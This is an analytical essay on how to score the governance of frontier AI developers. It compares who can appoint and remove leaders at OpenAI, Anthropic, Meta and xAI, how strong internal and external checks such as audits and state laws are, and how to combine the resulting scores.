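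On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* attributes the board's freedom to do this to the company's unusual structure, in which directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. The dismissal put the company's valuation of more than $80 billion at risk. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, pressed for Altman's return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

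The directors' power to dismiss worked as written when they voted Altman out. But they also needed staff who would work for someone else and investors who would keep funding the company, which no charter could provide. An outside review later concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that people still dispute exactly what happened.

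OpenAI gets a 1 for removal in use because the indicator measures only the outcome. That outcome may have had more to do with those particular directors than with the structure, though a single case isn't enough to tell. A board with a fuller explanation and a successor whom the staff respected might have prevailed.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The foundation owns 26 per cent of the equity, but under a memorandum with California's attorney general it can appoint and remove every director of the business. This is strong evidence on paper, because boards ordinarily dismiss a chief executive by simple majority and Altman's allies in the business can't take away the foundation's right. OpenAI scores 3 for removal on paper and 2 for appointment.

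Many people sit on both the foundation's board and the company's, which weakens the foundation's right to remove the company's directors. In July 2026, OpenAI named the chief executives of two banks, Nubank and BNY, to its "boards", in the plural, according to *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026). If the same people fill both boards, they would largely be removing themselves, and a chief executive who has persuaded one board has persuaded the other. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of directors in this position that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits."

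OpenAI has made some exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the foundation's safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. OpenAI therefore scores 2 on conflicts of interest. It scores 0 on penalties because Stokel-Walker's account of the 2025 terms includes nothing that would reduce a leader's pay for breaking a safety commitment.

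The score based on OpenAI's 2023 crisis should stay, with its date beside it, until something newer replaces it. The crisis tested a legal structure that no longer exists, which is a reason to give it less weight, but staff and investors still have a great deal of money at stake in who runs the company.

### Anthropic: four directors and three

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. Shareholders vote on the other three, and the founders control that vote.

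The founders' control comes from a single special share rather than from owning most of the company. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owns only about 2 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. The seven founders share a company, Founder LLC, which holds the special share and its 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters. Each founder has one vote on how to use the share's votes, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and a majority decides. Any four founders can therefore fill the three seats, but Amodei can't do so alone, or even with his sister Daniela, the company's president.

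The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself and has to act through directors, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. If the trustees lost confidence in Amodei but the three directors chosen by the founders supported him, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote for dismissal. If one of them sided with Amodei, he would keep his job by four votes to three. The trust could replace that director and try again, but the delay would give staff and investors time to organise, as they did at OpenAI. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that one of the trust's four seats is "trickier" than the rest. If the founders have any say over that seat, the trust may not have a reliable majority.

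Appointment scores a 2. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's board chose the first trustees in 2023 after a year-long search, and since then trustees have served one-year terms and elected their successors. Amodei can't replace them, but he was chief executive before the trust existed, so nobody has seen the trust choose a leader.

Anthropic earns a 3 on conflicts of interest because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. A 4 would require most directors to have no stake either. The way directors are nominated raises a further doubt. Nasdaq, where Anthropic trades, treats it as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. That exempts it from having a nominating committee of outside directors, and Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, on the committee, as Reuters reported in The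 Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. She therefore helps nominate the directors who oversee her brother.

The marks will need revising once most of the founders have left and their special share has lapsed, because the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders will vote on about a third of the seats each year, so they would need two annual elections to replace a majority.

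### Could somebody override the trust?

How much influence the trust's four seats carry has been in dispute since 2024, when AI Lab Watch argued that the trust might be powerless. Anthropic had not published the agreement that set up the trust, or disclosed how large a supermajority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. A few investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares. Even if stockholders never voted, trustees who knew they could might avoid offending them. AI Lab Watch objected that Anthropic took credit for a safeguard while withholding the details outsiders needed to judge it. It did not claim that the trust should have unlimited power.

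Lawyers who designed the trust had already defended the override in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). They called the trust a "modest experiment" and explained that the required supermajority would grow as experience accumulated and the technology became more powerful. Anthropic reasoned that such a structure is rarely right on the first try, so somebody must be able to repair it.

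The thresholds came out when AI Lab Watch obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware. According to ailabwatch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, changing the trust from November 2025 onwards would take one of two votes:

- 85 per cent of all voting power, or
- 75 per cent of the founders' voting stock, half of the stock from the first major funding round and 75 per cent of the other voting preferred stock.

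Either way, 75 per cent of the board also had to agree, which meant four of the five directors. The trust was entitled to elect three of the five, so at least two of its choices would have had to consent. Investors couldn't have overridden the trust by themselves, which answers much of the original worry. The post still objected that the trust agreement remained secret.

Defenders of the trust also point to its board majority and to the safety reports it receives before a model's release. The majority is stronger evidence than the reports, because reading a report lets the trustees inspect but gives them no extra power over Amodei.

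Critics respond that a legal right does not guarantee influence. The trust was supposed to elect its first director in autumn 2023, and Anthropic announced the choice, Jay Kreps, in May 2024. The delay could reflect a careful search or trustees who don't treat the job as urgent. In the discussion under AI Lab Watch's post, one reader distinguished structures that are "ineffective by design" from those that are "ineffective in practice". The charter is evidence that the trust is not ineffective by design. Only a disagreement between the trust and the founders could show whether it is ineffective in practice, and none is on public record.

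The listing then changed who might override the trust. Google and Amazon now get shares without general voting rights, so the investors AI Lab Watch worried about have lost most of their say. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Employees vote on such special matters through their own class of shares, and how many votes they get depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

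If that reading is right, the new override is a bigger problem for accountability than the old one. Investors would have been a third party to a dispute between the trust and the chief executive, whereas the founders include the chief executive and would be voting with staff who work for him. Founders and staff acting together also brought Altman back in 2023, but at Anthropic they would have a formal vote. During that crisis, Anthropic's general counsel told anxious investors that the same thing couldn't happen at Anthropic. He may only have meant that the company would avoid such chaos, but his statement would also be true if nobody could dismiss the chief executive.

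The employees might side with the trust, and Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very hard to change because several parties must agree. Removal on paper gets a 2 for now. It would rise to 3 if the current charter requires the consent of the trust's directors, as the old one did. With seven directors, the old 75 per cent rule would require six votes, including at least three of the trust's four.

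### Meta and xAI: when one person has the votes

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, holds a majority of the shareholder votes because his shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. Shareholders elect the directors every year, but he decides the result. Meta scores 0 for appointment and 0 for removal on paper, like Linden, the invented company whose founder nobody can remove.

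Meta also gets a 0 for removal in use. Shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company resisted them, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. A payment of that size may change what the company does, but Meta pays it and Zuckerberg keeps his post, so under the sorting rule it is evidence of an external check.

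Meta and Anthropic each get a 1 for penalties because American stock exchanges require listed companies to recover executives' bonuses if the accounts used to calculate them turn out to be wrong. These rules do nothing about a broken safety commitment. At Meta, Zuckerberg has long taken a salary of one dollar, so there would be little to recover from him.

xAI adds a link to the chain, since SpaceX bought it in 2026. Whoever runs xAI answers to SpaceX's board, and the board to SpaceX's shareholders. Reuters reports that SpaceX's own listing concentrated power with Elon Musk, its chief executive. If he holds more than half the votes, xAI gets the same two zeros as Meta, and the marks below assume that he does. Google DeepMind has the same extra link, because its chief executive answers to the leaders of the company that owns it.

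### The marks side by side

These marks are provisional, and a scorer with full access to each company's bylaws and pay contracts might change several of them. The last column gives the average of the four marks that depend on documents, as a percentage of the maximum. It excludes the mark for removal in use.

| Company | Appointment | Removal on paper | Conflicts of interest | Personal penalties | Removal in use | Average on paper |
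|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Untested | 50 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |
| Meta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| xAI, within SpaceX | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Untested | 13 |

Removal in use has its own column because there is no fair way to average it in. If the scorer skips the indicator wherever it is untested, Anthropic gets 50 and OpenAI drops to 40, partly because OpenAI's board once tried to use its power. If "untested" counts as 0, the two companies tie at 40, and Anthropic loses points for never having had a reason to dismiss anyone. Showing the two numbers separately lets readers decide how much a failed attempt should count against a company.

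The order of the top two could easily change. They are about six points apart, which is the value of one mark, so the dispute over who can override the trust is enough to decide whether Anthropic leads. Meta and xAI are much further behind, and most corrections would not close that gap. It comes mainly from whether one person holds most of the votes, which anyone can look up.

### Whether character and competence can be scored

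None of the five indicators measures whether a leader is honest, careful or good at the job. Yet the companies rely on these qualities. Anthropic's board looked for "strong character" in its first trustees, and the company's filing describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

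A leader's track record offers some evidence of character. The best evidence is a decision in which the leader lost money or standing by doing the right thing, and outsiders could see the loss at the time. Such decisions are rare, and even a well-documented event can support opposite conclusions. In November 2023, directors who had worked with Altman said he had not been candid with them, while his employees revolted to get him back. Anyone scoring his character that month would have had to choose which group to believe, and would probably have relied on their existing opinion of him.

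Competence is a little easier to score because it relates to a task. The banker who joined OpenAI's board and now chairs its audit committee is plainly qualified to read accounts. It is less clear whether he can tell if a chief executive is playing down a dangerous result, and a long career in banking is weak evidence either way. Thezvi similarly thinks Anthropic's trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. A scorer could record how many of the people who judge a leader have worked on the risks in question, which doesn't require an opinion of their wisdom.

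A company's reputation also affects how reviewers grade it. Reviewers who admire its research tend to interpret ambiguous facts about its leaders favourably, while those who dislike a founder tend to interpret them unfavourably. Psychologists call this the halo effect. Outsiders can't check how much it influenced the Future of Life Institute's experts, because their individual grades are confidential. Removing names from the evidence would help a little, but most reviewers would still recognise a company whose trust elects four of its seven directors.

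A score based on the character of a company's overseers can also change when one of them leaves, even if the company's rules stay the same. Christiano, for example, was one of Anthropic's first trustees and is now a director of OpenAI's foundation, so his character would have counted toward Anthropic's score in 2023 and OpenAI's in 2026. A score based on the company's process changes only when the company changes that process. Outsiders can check the process, and a company that scores badly knows what to fix.

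A company can copy good procedures and still appoint somebody reckless, so a process score shouldn't be read as a verdict on the leader. But a score for character would mostly reflect what the reviewers already believed, and it would look as reliable as the marks for voting rights beside it.

A scorecard can instead publish an unscored list of what each leader has done. The list would have dated entries for public commitments kept or broken, such as pledges to pause development, for court findings, and for statements that turned out to be false. Each entry needs a source, and where accounts conflict, as they do over Altman's dismissal, the entry should give both.

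## Scoring the external checks

Even when nobody can remove a chief executive, directors, employees, hired testers or state officials may be able to stop her worst decisions. These checks differ so much that a scorer should mark each one separately before scoring the company. Each mark depends on what the checkers can see, what they can do about a bad decision, who controls their jobs and money, whether they have to act, and what happened when they tried.

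### Five properties of a check

| Mark | Access to information | Power to stop or punish | Independence | Duty to act | Record of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Published material only | It can only advise the decision-makers | The decision-makers appoint it, pay it and can dismiss it as they like | It looks only when the company invites it | It had reason to object and kept quiet |
| 1 | The system from outside, plus documents the company selects | It can report to the public or to somebody with the power to act | As 0, but binding rules limit how they use that control | It may look, but nothing requires it to | It objected, and the company went ahead |
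| 2 | Internal records, staff interviews and some of the system's inner workings | It can impose a fine below 1 per cent of yearly revenue, or block a decision unless the decision-makers override it | The board controls appointment, pay and dismissal | Its rules require it to look at set times or after set events | It objected, and the company changed its plans |
| 3 | Any system, record or employee it asks for | It can impose a larger fine, or order the company to withdraw a model | An outside body controls appointment and dismissal, though the company pays | As 2, and it must report its findings outside the company | It blocked or punished a decision, and the outcome held |
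| 4 | As 3, with ways to find what the company hides | It can block a release in advance, and the decision-makers cannot override it | The company controls none of the three | As 3, and it must act when a decision crosses a stated limit | As 3, with published reasons |

The threshold of 1 per cent of revenue is a judgement. A fine of that size is less than four days' sales, and a smaller one is unlikely to change a decision about a major product. As with the marks for leaders, a company that publishes nothing gets 0 in the first four columns, and a check that has never been needed gets "untested" in the last.

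A scorer who needs one mark for a check can take the lowest of the first four. Averaging them would be a mistake, because a 3 for access shouldn't make up for a 0 on power. A reviewer who can read every file but can't act on what she finds won't stop a release. The lowest mark can hide improvement, however, because a tester who gains far better access but still has no power keeps the same mark. The full row should therefore appear beside the single mark.

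### Checks inside the company

OpenAI's arrangements in October 2024 show how a weak check can undermine a stronger one. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) describes how warnings were supposed to reach the company's leaders and board. A research team called Preparedness tested new models for dangerous abilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group. The group decided which cases to send to the leaders and the board. The leaders then chose what to do, and the board could veto their choice.

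The board had as much power over a release as the scale allows, but it relied on the group for information. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board. Membership rotated every year, and nothing in OpenAI's framework protected members from dismissal. If Preparedness found a risk that the group decided wasn't real, the group could recommend doing nothing, and the directors would have little reason to use their veto.

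Under Caputo's remedy, modelled on the Federal Reserve, the board would have to approve each appointment, members would be protected against dismissal, and a fund that doesn't depend on the company's growth would pay for their work. These changes would raise the group's independence score from 0 to 2 but wouldn't raise its power score, since members could still only make recommendations and send cases to the board.

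Caputo accepts that protected safety teams would slow decisions and use money that could go into products. Making a team hard to dismiss also makes it harder to correct when it is wrong. He also cites Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law scholar, who argues that a company will get rid of any internal team unless the company's basic structure gives somebody enough power to counterbalance the chief executive. On that view, the team's protection lasts only as long as the board is willing and able to defend it. Caputo thinks companies would need outside regulation even with protected teams.

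An internal audit team would give the directors a second source of information. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes auditors who follow a board-approved plan and should have unrestricted access to internal information. They can examine the models, the systems around them (such as access controls and monitoring), or how the company makes decisions. Findings about a model go out of date quickly because people keep discovering new ways past its safeguards. It costs less to establish who can approve or override a release, and those findings last longer. A developer could therefore start by having its auditors check whether recent releases followed the company's own approval rules.

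According to the paper, major models come out roughly every 110 days. An auditor who reports once a year would review about three releases, all after they had shipped.

European rules encourage internal audit without quite requiring it. Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to make the board, or an equivalent body, responsible for assurance that their risk management is adequate. The code lets them choose who does this work, so signing it does not by itself earn a company any points for independence.

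Some specialists would score internal audit lower than this scale does. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) consider it too close to the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own. That is a reasonable objection, because internal auditors work for the company they audit. But a team that only the board can dismiss has more job security than a tester whom the chief executive can drop, and the scale should reflect that difference.

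The table gives marks for these arrangements on paper.

| Check | Access | Power | Independence | Duty | Lowest mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board committee with a veto, relying on the advisory group | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Advisory group, as at OpenAI in 2024 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| The same group with Caputo's protections | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Internal audit reporting to the board | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

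None of these checks scores above 1 alone, but two of them combined could score higher. If internal auditors reported directly to a committee with a veto, the committee's score for access would rise to 3. Requiring the committee in writing to review every major release would raise its score for duty to 2, making 2 its lowest mark. A board could make both changes without a new law or an outside firm.

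### Outside testers and auditors

Outside reviews range from a few weeks of testing to years of inspection. Brundage and colleagues sort them into four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in her conclusion. They call their own cost estimates very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors see | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
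| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from outside, and some internal documents | Anything the company hides; gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months at least | Some inner workings, decision records, past incidents and staff from several departments | Systems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
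| 3, high | Several years | Every model, and any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | As level 3, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

When the paper came out in January 2026, only the first level was achievable. The paper recommended that level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and described the other two as not yet feasible. Several of its authors work for organisations that test, certify or insure AI systems, so they stand to gain from demand for audits, although that doesn't make their distinctions less useful.

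The levels closely match the access column, so a scorer can copy them across. They also bring some independence, because the requirements tighten as the level rises. At the first level, auditors only have to disclose conflicts of interest. At the second, they must also observe waiting periods when moving between an auditor and a developer, and avoid relying too heavily on one client. At the third, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. But no level gives the auditor any power over a release, so a company could still release a model that the most thorough audit had found dangerous.

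An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company that built it. Developers run many versions of their models at once, including internal ones with fewer safeguards, so an audit of the public product may miss the riskiest version. Engineers can also make the result obsolete by loosening a filter the following week. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, and a scorer should give more credit for wide access than for exhaustive tests of one model.

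Payment is the hardest problem for independence. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the result, an auditor may soften a finding to keep the client. Brundage and colleagues note that letting companies choose their own auditors has caused recurring problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying by the end of 2026. Excluding everyone who holds shares in AI companies might leave too few auditors, because many of the people who understand these systems hold such shares. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company under audit and let others take part if they disclose theirs.

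Some of the evidence a scorer needs comes from the Future of Life Institute's survey questions about evaluators' ties to a company and their "material" commercial dependence on it. An evaluator scores 0 or 1 for independence if any of the answers is "yes". Even if every answer is "no", the scorer can't assume the evaluator is independent, because a firm with no shares in a developer and no seat on its board may still want the developer to hire it again.

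"Material" needs a numerical threshold so that answers from different companies can be compared. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields often set it at 10 or 15 per cent of an auditor's yearly fees, but they suspect that AI may need a higher limit because there are so few potential clients. For example, an auditor who charges $1 million for a second-level audit, a figure based on their cost estimates, would need yearly fees of $10 million to stay within a 10 per cent limit, which rules out a small specialist firm.

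Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey. The other four companies would get 0 for their evaluators' independence unless public documents supported a higher mark. The companies that answered have a reason to describe their evaluators as independent, so a scorer could send the evaluators the same questions and compare the replies.

### Which laws were in force in December 2026

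An official whom the company neither appoints nor pays gets a 4 for independence almost automatically. Officials score lower on the other properties, and several of the laws that scorecards might count haven't taken effect yet.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | What it requires | Who can act, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes: duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, enforcement powers over them since August 2026 | Documentation for all such models; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable | The European Commission can demand documents, test a model, order its withdrawal and fine its developer |
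| California's SB 53 | Yes, since January 2026 | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports within 15 days | The attorney general can seek penalties in court |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 | Similar duties, with incident reports within 72 hours | The Department of Financial Services can write rules and enforce them |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No, it starts on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | The attorney general can seek penalties in court |

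The EU Act gives officials the most power. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gets a 3 for power because it can order a company to withdraw a model but doesn't approve releases in advance. It gets a 1 for duty because it may investigate but usually doesn't have to. By December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, too short a time to judge how it uses them.

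American state laws mainly require companies to publish their plans. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks, in the states and abroad. This approach is weak on verification. Before Illinois acted, the law firm Akerman noted that neither California nor New York had a clear way to check whether a developer follows its own framework.

New York may develop one. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the financial department's rulemaking and enforcement powers as broad, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office within the department will write the rules. The department also supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience inspecting reluctant companies. Until the department publishes its rules, a scorer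 can't tell how much of that experience will carry over.

Illinois requires audits of AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, but its penalties are small for companies of this size. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). A first penalty therefore can't exceed 0.2 per cent of a developer's revenue. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the maximum would be $1 million for a first violation in Illinois and $300 million under the EU Act. Illinois's attorney general therefore scores 2 for power. California's also scores 2, because penalties there are capped at $1 million per violation.

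Congress could still change what the states require. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by 2 December 2026. A December 2025 executive order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order is not a statute and doesn't repeal those laws.

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar new duties for developers on risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In November, one of its sponsors was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Depending on which version passes, Congress could limit the Illinois audits before the first one happens.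 A score for a law that hasn't started should show when its status was last checked.

Companies also made two sets of voluntary promises in September 2026. Six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Earlier that month, Anthropic committed to letting third-party evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, and companies can withdraw their pledges.

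Embedded evaluators might still see more than any official does. If they could go anywhere in the company for several years, they would score a 3 for access. Their other scores depend on who picks them, whether they may publish their findings, and whether the company can remove them. Neither a signature nor a speech settles these points, so a scorer should give both promises a 0 until the written terms are available.

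### A paid test and a statutory audit, scored

Suppose Harrow, the invented company whose chief executive alone decides on every release, hires a firm to test its next model. The firm gets three weeks and a connection to the model, and its contract forbids it to publish anything without Harrow's consent. Suppose Harrow also grows large enough that Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires it to be audited.

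| Property | Paid test before release | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | 1: the model from outside, and documents Harrow selects | 2: all materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what Harrow publishes |
| Power to stop or punish | 0: the firm can only advise the chief executive | 1: the findings go to the public and the attorney general, who can sue |
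| Independence | 0: Harrow chooses the firm, pays it and need not hire it again | 1: the same, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result |
| Duty to act | 0: the firm looks because Harrow invited it | 3: the auditor must look every year and write a report, which Harrow must publish |
| Record of use | Untested | Untested until 2028 |
| Lowest of the first four | 0 | 1 |

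The audit does better on every property that can be scored, mostly because a law backs it. But calling it "independent" overstates its advantage. The audit clause doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one developer, so a firm could earn all of its income from Harrow. Harrow may restrict what the auditor copies or takes away, and even her note-taking. It can also redact both the published report and the attorney general's copy to protect trade secrets or security, though it must describe and justify what it removes as far as those concerns allow.

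The audit also measures Harrow mainly against its own promises. The law lists the subjects a safety framework must cover, including how the company reviews risks before a release, but it lets the company decide how much risk is acceptable. A developer could therefore pass the audit by following a lax framework.

Testing before launch is still necessary even if the audit gets a high mark, because the auditor may not arrive until months after launch. An engineer who finds a dangerous ability three weeks before launch can still warn somebody.

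Harrow could raise the marks for its test without spending much. If the directors hired the firm and controlled its contract, independence would rise to 2. Power would also rise to 2 if Harrow's framework made a failed test a veto unless the chief executive overruled it in writing. Duty would rise to 3 if the framework required a test before every major release and required that the results go to a regulator. Access would then have the lowest mark, at 1. A longer test that included internal records and staff interviews could raise it.

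### Laws that cover many companies at once

Each company sets its own rules for its board and testers, but a law applies to every developer that meets its conditions. A strong law is therefore poor evidence of how one company differs from others. For example, the Future of Life Institute used the same sentence about China's regulatory environment to explain the ratings of all three Chinese companies.

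Z.ai scored 0.88 overall and DeepSeek 0.47, but both operate under Chinese law, so the law can't easily explain the gap. Mistral came last with 0.33, even though it is based in the European Union, which the institute calls a leader in AI safety regulation. Some reviewers may have given the Chinese companies credit for their country's laws but not done the same for Mistral, or Mistral's own conduct may have outweighed any credit. The institute's published grades can't distinguish these explanations.

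If a scorer leaves law out, the scores describe only what each company has set up for itself, which allows a fair comparison between companies in the same country. This also avoids counting one practice twice, since much of California's law requires practices that major companies already claimed to follow, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* points out. But leaving law out would cut the mark for checks at Linden, the invented company, from 90 to almost nothing, even though Linden's founder cannot release anything without a public supervisor's signature.

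Scoring exposure to law avoids that mistake. The scorer lists the laws that bind a company and marks each regulator on the five properties. This method comes closest to showing what could stop the company's leaders. Exposure varies even within a jurisdiction. California's law applies only to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. In October 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported estimates that only a few models exceeded that threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, and that DeepSeek's latest models were below it. A company could therefore reduce its exposure by training more efficiently, without becoming any safer.

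The drawback of scoring exposure to external checks is that a company's marks can change without the company doing anything. Every large developer covered by Illinois's law will have to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, even if it would never have agreed to one. If Congress then overrode the law, the requirement would end for all of them at once. Readers who saw a company's mark rise would naturally assume the company had improved.

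Scoring compliance solves this, because companies under the same law can behave differently. One may publish its framework on time and report an incident within the 72 hours Illinois allows, while another is late with both. But compliance describes a company's conduct, not the strength of the check on it, since a careful company might comply fully with a law that no official enforces.

The public will also see little evidence of compliance for some time. Illinois exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests, and the state's yearly summary, due from January 2029, will combine the incidents without naming companies. The audit reports will name them, but none will exist before 2028. Until then, outsiders can check whether a company has published the documents that California requires, but they can do little to check whether it keeps the commitments in them.

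It is best to give law its own column. The main score for checks would cover what the company has chosen to arrange, including its board's powers, its auditors and any voluntary code it has signed. The law column would mark the regulators that can act against the company, so companies under identical laws would get the same marks. Readers comparing two developers in California could ignore that column, but it would show the supervisor to anyone who wants to know what could stop Linden's founder. Compliance with the law can count towards the company's main score once auditors have reported on it. Statutory audits are especially useful here because they produce a separate report on each company the law covers.

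## One number or two

A scorer who has rated a company's leaders and its external checks still has to decide what to publish. She can print the two scores separately, plot them on a chart, or combine them in one of several ways. Her choice can change which company ranks first, even though the two scores for each company stay the same.

### Three companies under six rules

Company A scores 80 out of 100 on leadership, meaning how it selects its decision-makers and holds them to account, and 20 on external checks. Company B scores 50 on both. Company C scores 20 on leadership and 80 on external checks. In the table, L is the leadership score and E is the external checks score.

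| Way of reporting | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two scores | L and E, side by side | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 20 and 80 |
| Two-way chart | A point L across and E up | Bottom right | Centre | Top left |
| Average | (L + E) ÷ 2 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Geometric mean | √(L × E) | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Lower score | The smaller of L and E | 20 | 50 | 20 |
| Pass mark on each, here 40 | Pass if L and E are both at least 40 | Fail | Pass | Fail |

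The average suits a scorer who believes that a point on leadership is always worth a point on checks, however low either score is. In an example from the OECD handbook on composite indicators, one imaginary country scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four indicators, and another scores 6 on all four. Both average 6, though life in the two countries would be very different. The geometric mean (here, the fourth root of the product) is 2.14 for the uneven country and 6 for the even one.

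A scorer who prefers the geometric mean believes that a strength only partly makes up for a weakness, and less so the deeper the weakness. Ten more points on checks would raise company A's geometric mean from 40 to 49, while ten more on leadership would raise it only to 42. The average rises by five either way, so scoring by the average gives A no particular reason to work on its weak side. In 2010, the United Nations Development Programme switched its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income, from an average to a geometric mean.

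The geometric mean still allows a good deal of compensation. Company A could give up almost four points of leadership for one more point on checks and keep its score of 40. A company with 40 on both dimensions would also score 40. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) argue that this drawback affects all power means, a family of formulas that includes both the average and the geometric mean. For two scores, the formula is ((Lᵖ + Eᵖ) ÷ 2)^(1/p). Setting p to 1 gives the average, and values close to 0 approximate the geometric mean. At −1, companies A and C score 32, and as p falls further they approach 20, their lower score. A scorer can therefore choose how much compensation to allow, but she still needs another way to distinguish companies with the same mean.

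Using the lower score fits the belief that governance fails at its weakest point, but it also means that A's leadership score could fall from 80 to 20 without changing the result.

Using a pass mark means assuming that minimum standards matter and that differences above or below the line don't. The result depends heavily on who sets the line, since all three companies pass at 20 and none passes at 60. The Corporate Library, a firm that rated companies for investors, used a similar rule. *Rating the Ratings* (Daines, Gow and Larcker, 2008) describes how its analysts looked for significant risk in four areas, including executive pay and takeover defences. A company with a problem in one area could get no better than a C, and a company with problems in two areas got a D, however well it did in the others.

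### Whether one safeguard can replace the other

The geometric mean and the lower score both penalise imbalance, but there is a respectable argument for rewarding it. Suppose the scores were probabilities. Company A's leaders would avoid 80 per cent of potential disasters, and its checks would stop 20 per cent of the rest, so 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent, would get through. The figure is the same for C, but for B it is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. This makes B the worst of the three, although it is the best under the geometric mean. The corresponding score is 100 − (100 − L) × (100 − E) ÷ 100, which gives A and C 84 and B 75.

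The scores aren't probabilities. A company with excellent voting rules may still have leaders who get most of their decisions wrong. The calculation also depends on the checks working equally well whoever is in charge. A founder who controls the votes may be able to replace a board that uses its veto, so the lower score is a better guide in that case. The probability formula is more reasonable when the check is a public supervisor, whom the founder can't replace.

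Research on ordinary companies gives some support to each side. *The Promise and Peril of Corporate Governance Indices* (Bhagat, Bolton and Romano, 2008) reviews two studies that compared a company's internal oversight with its exposure to hostile takeovers, in which an outsider buys control and can replace the managers. In one of them, Cremers and Nair found that exposure to takeovers went with unusually high stock returns only if the company also had a large, active shareholder, and that such a shareholder made a difference only where takeovers were possible. If safeguards depend on each other like this, a scorer should penalise imbalance between them.

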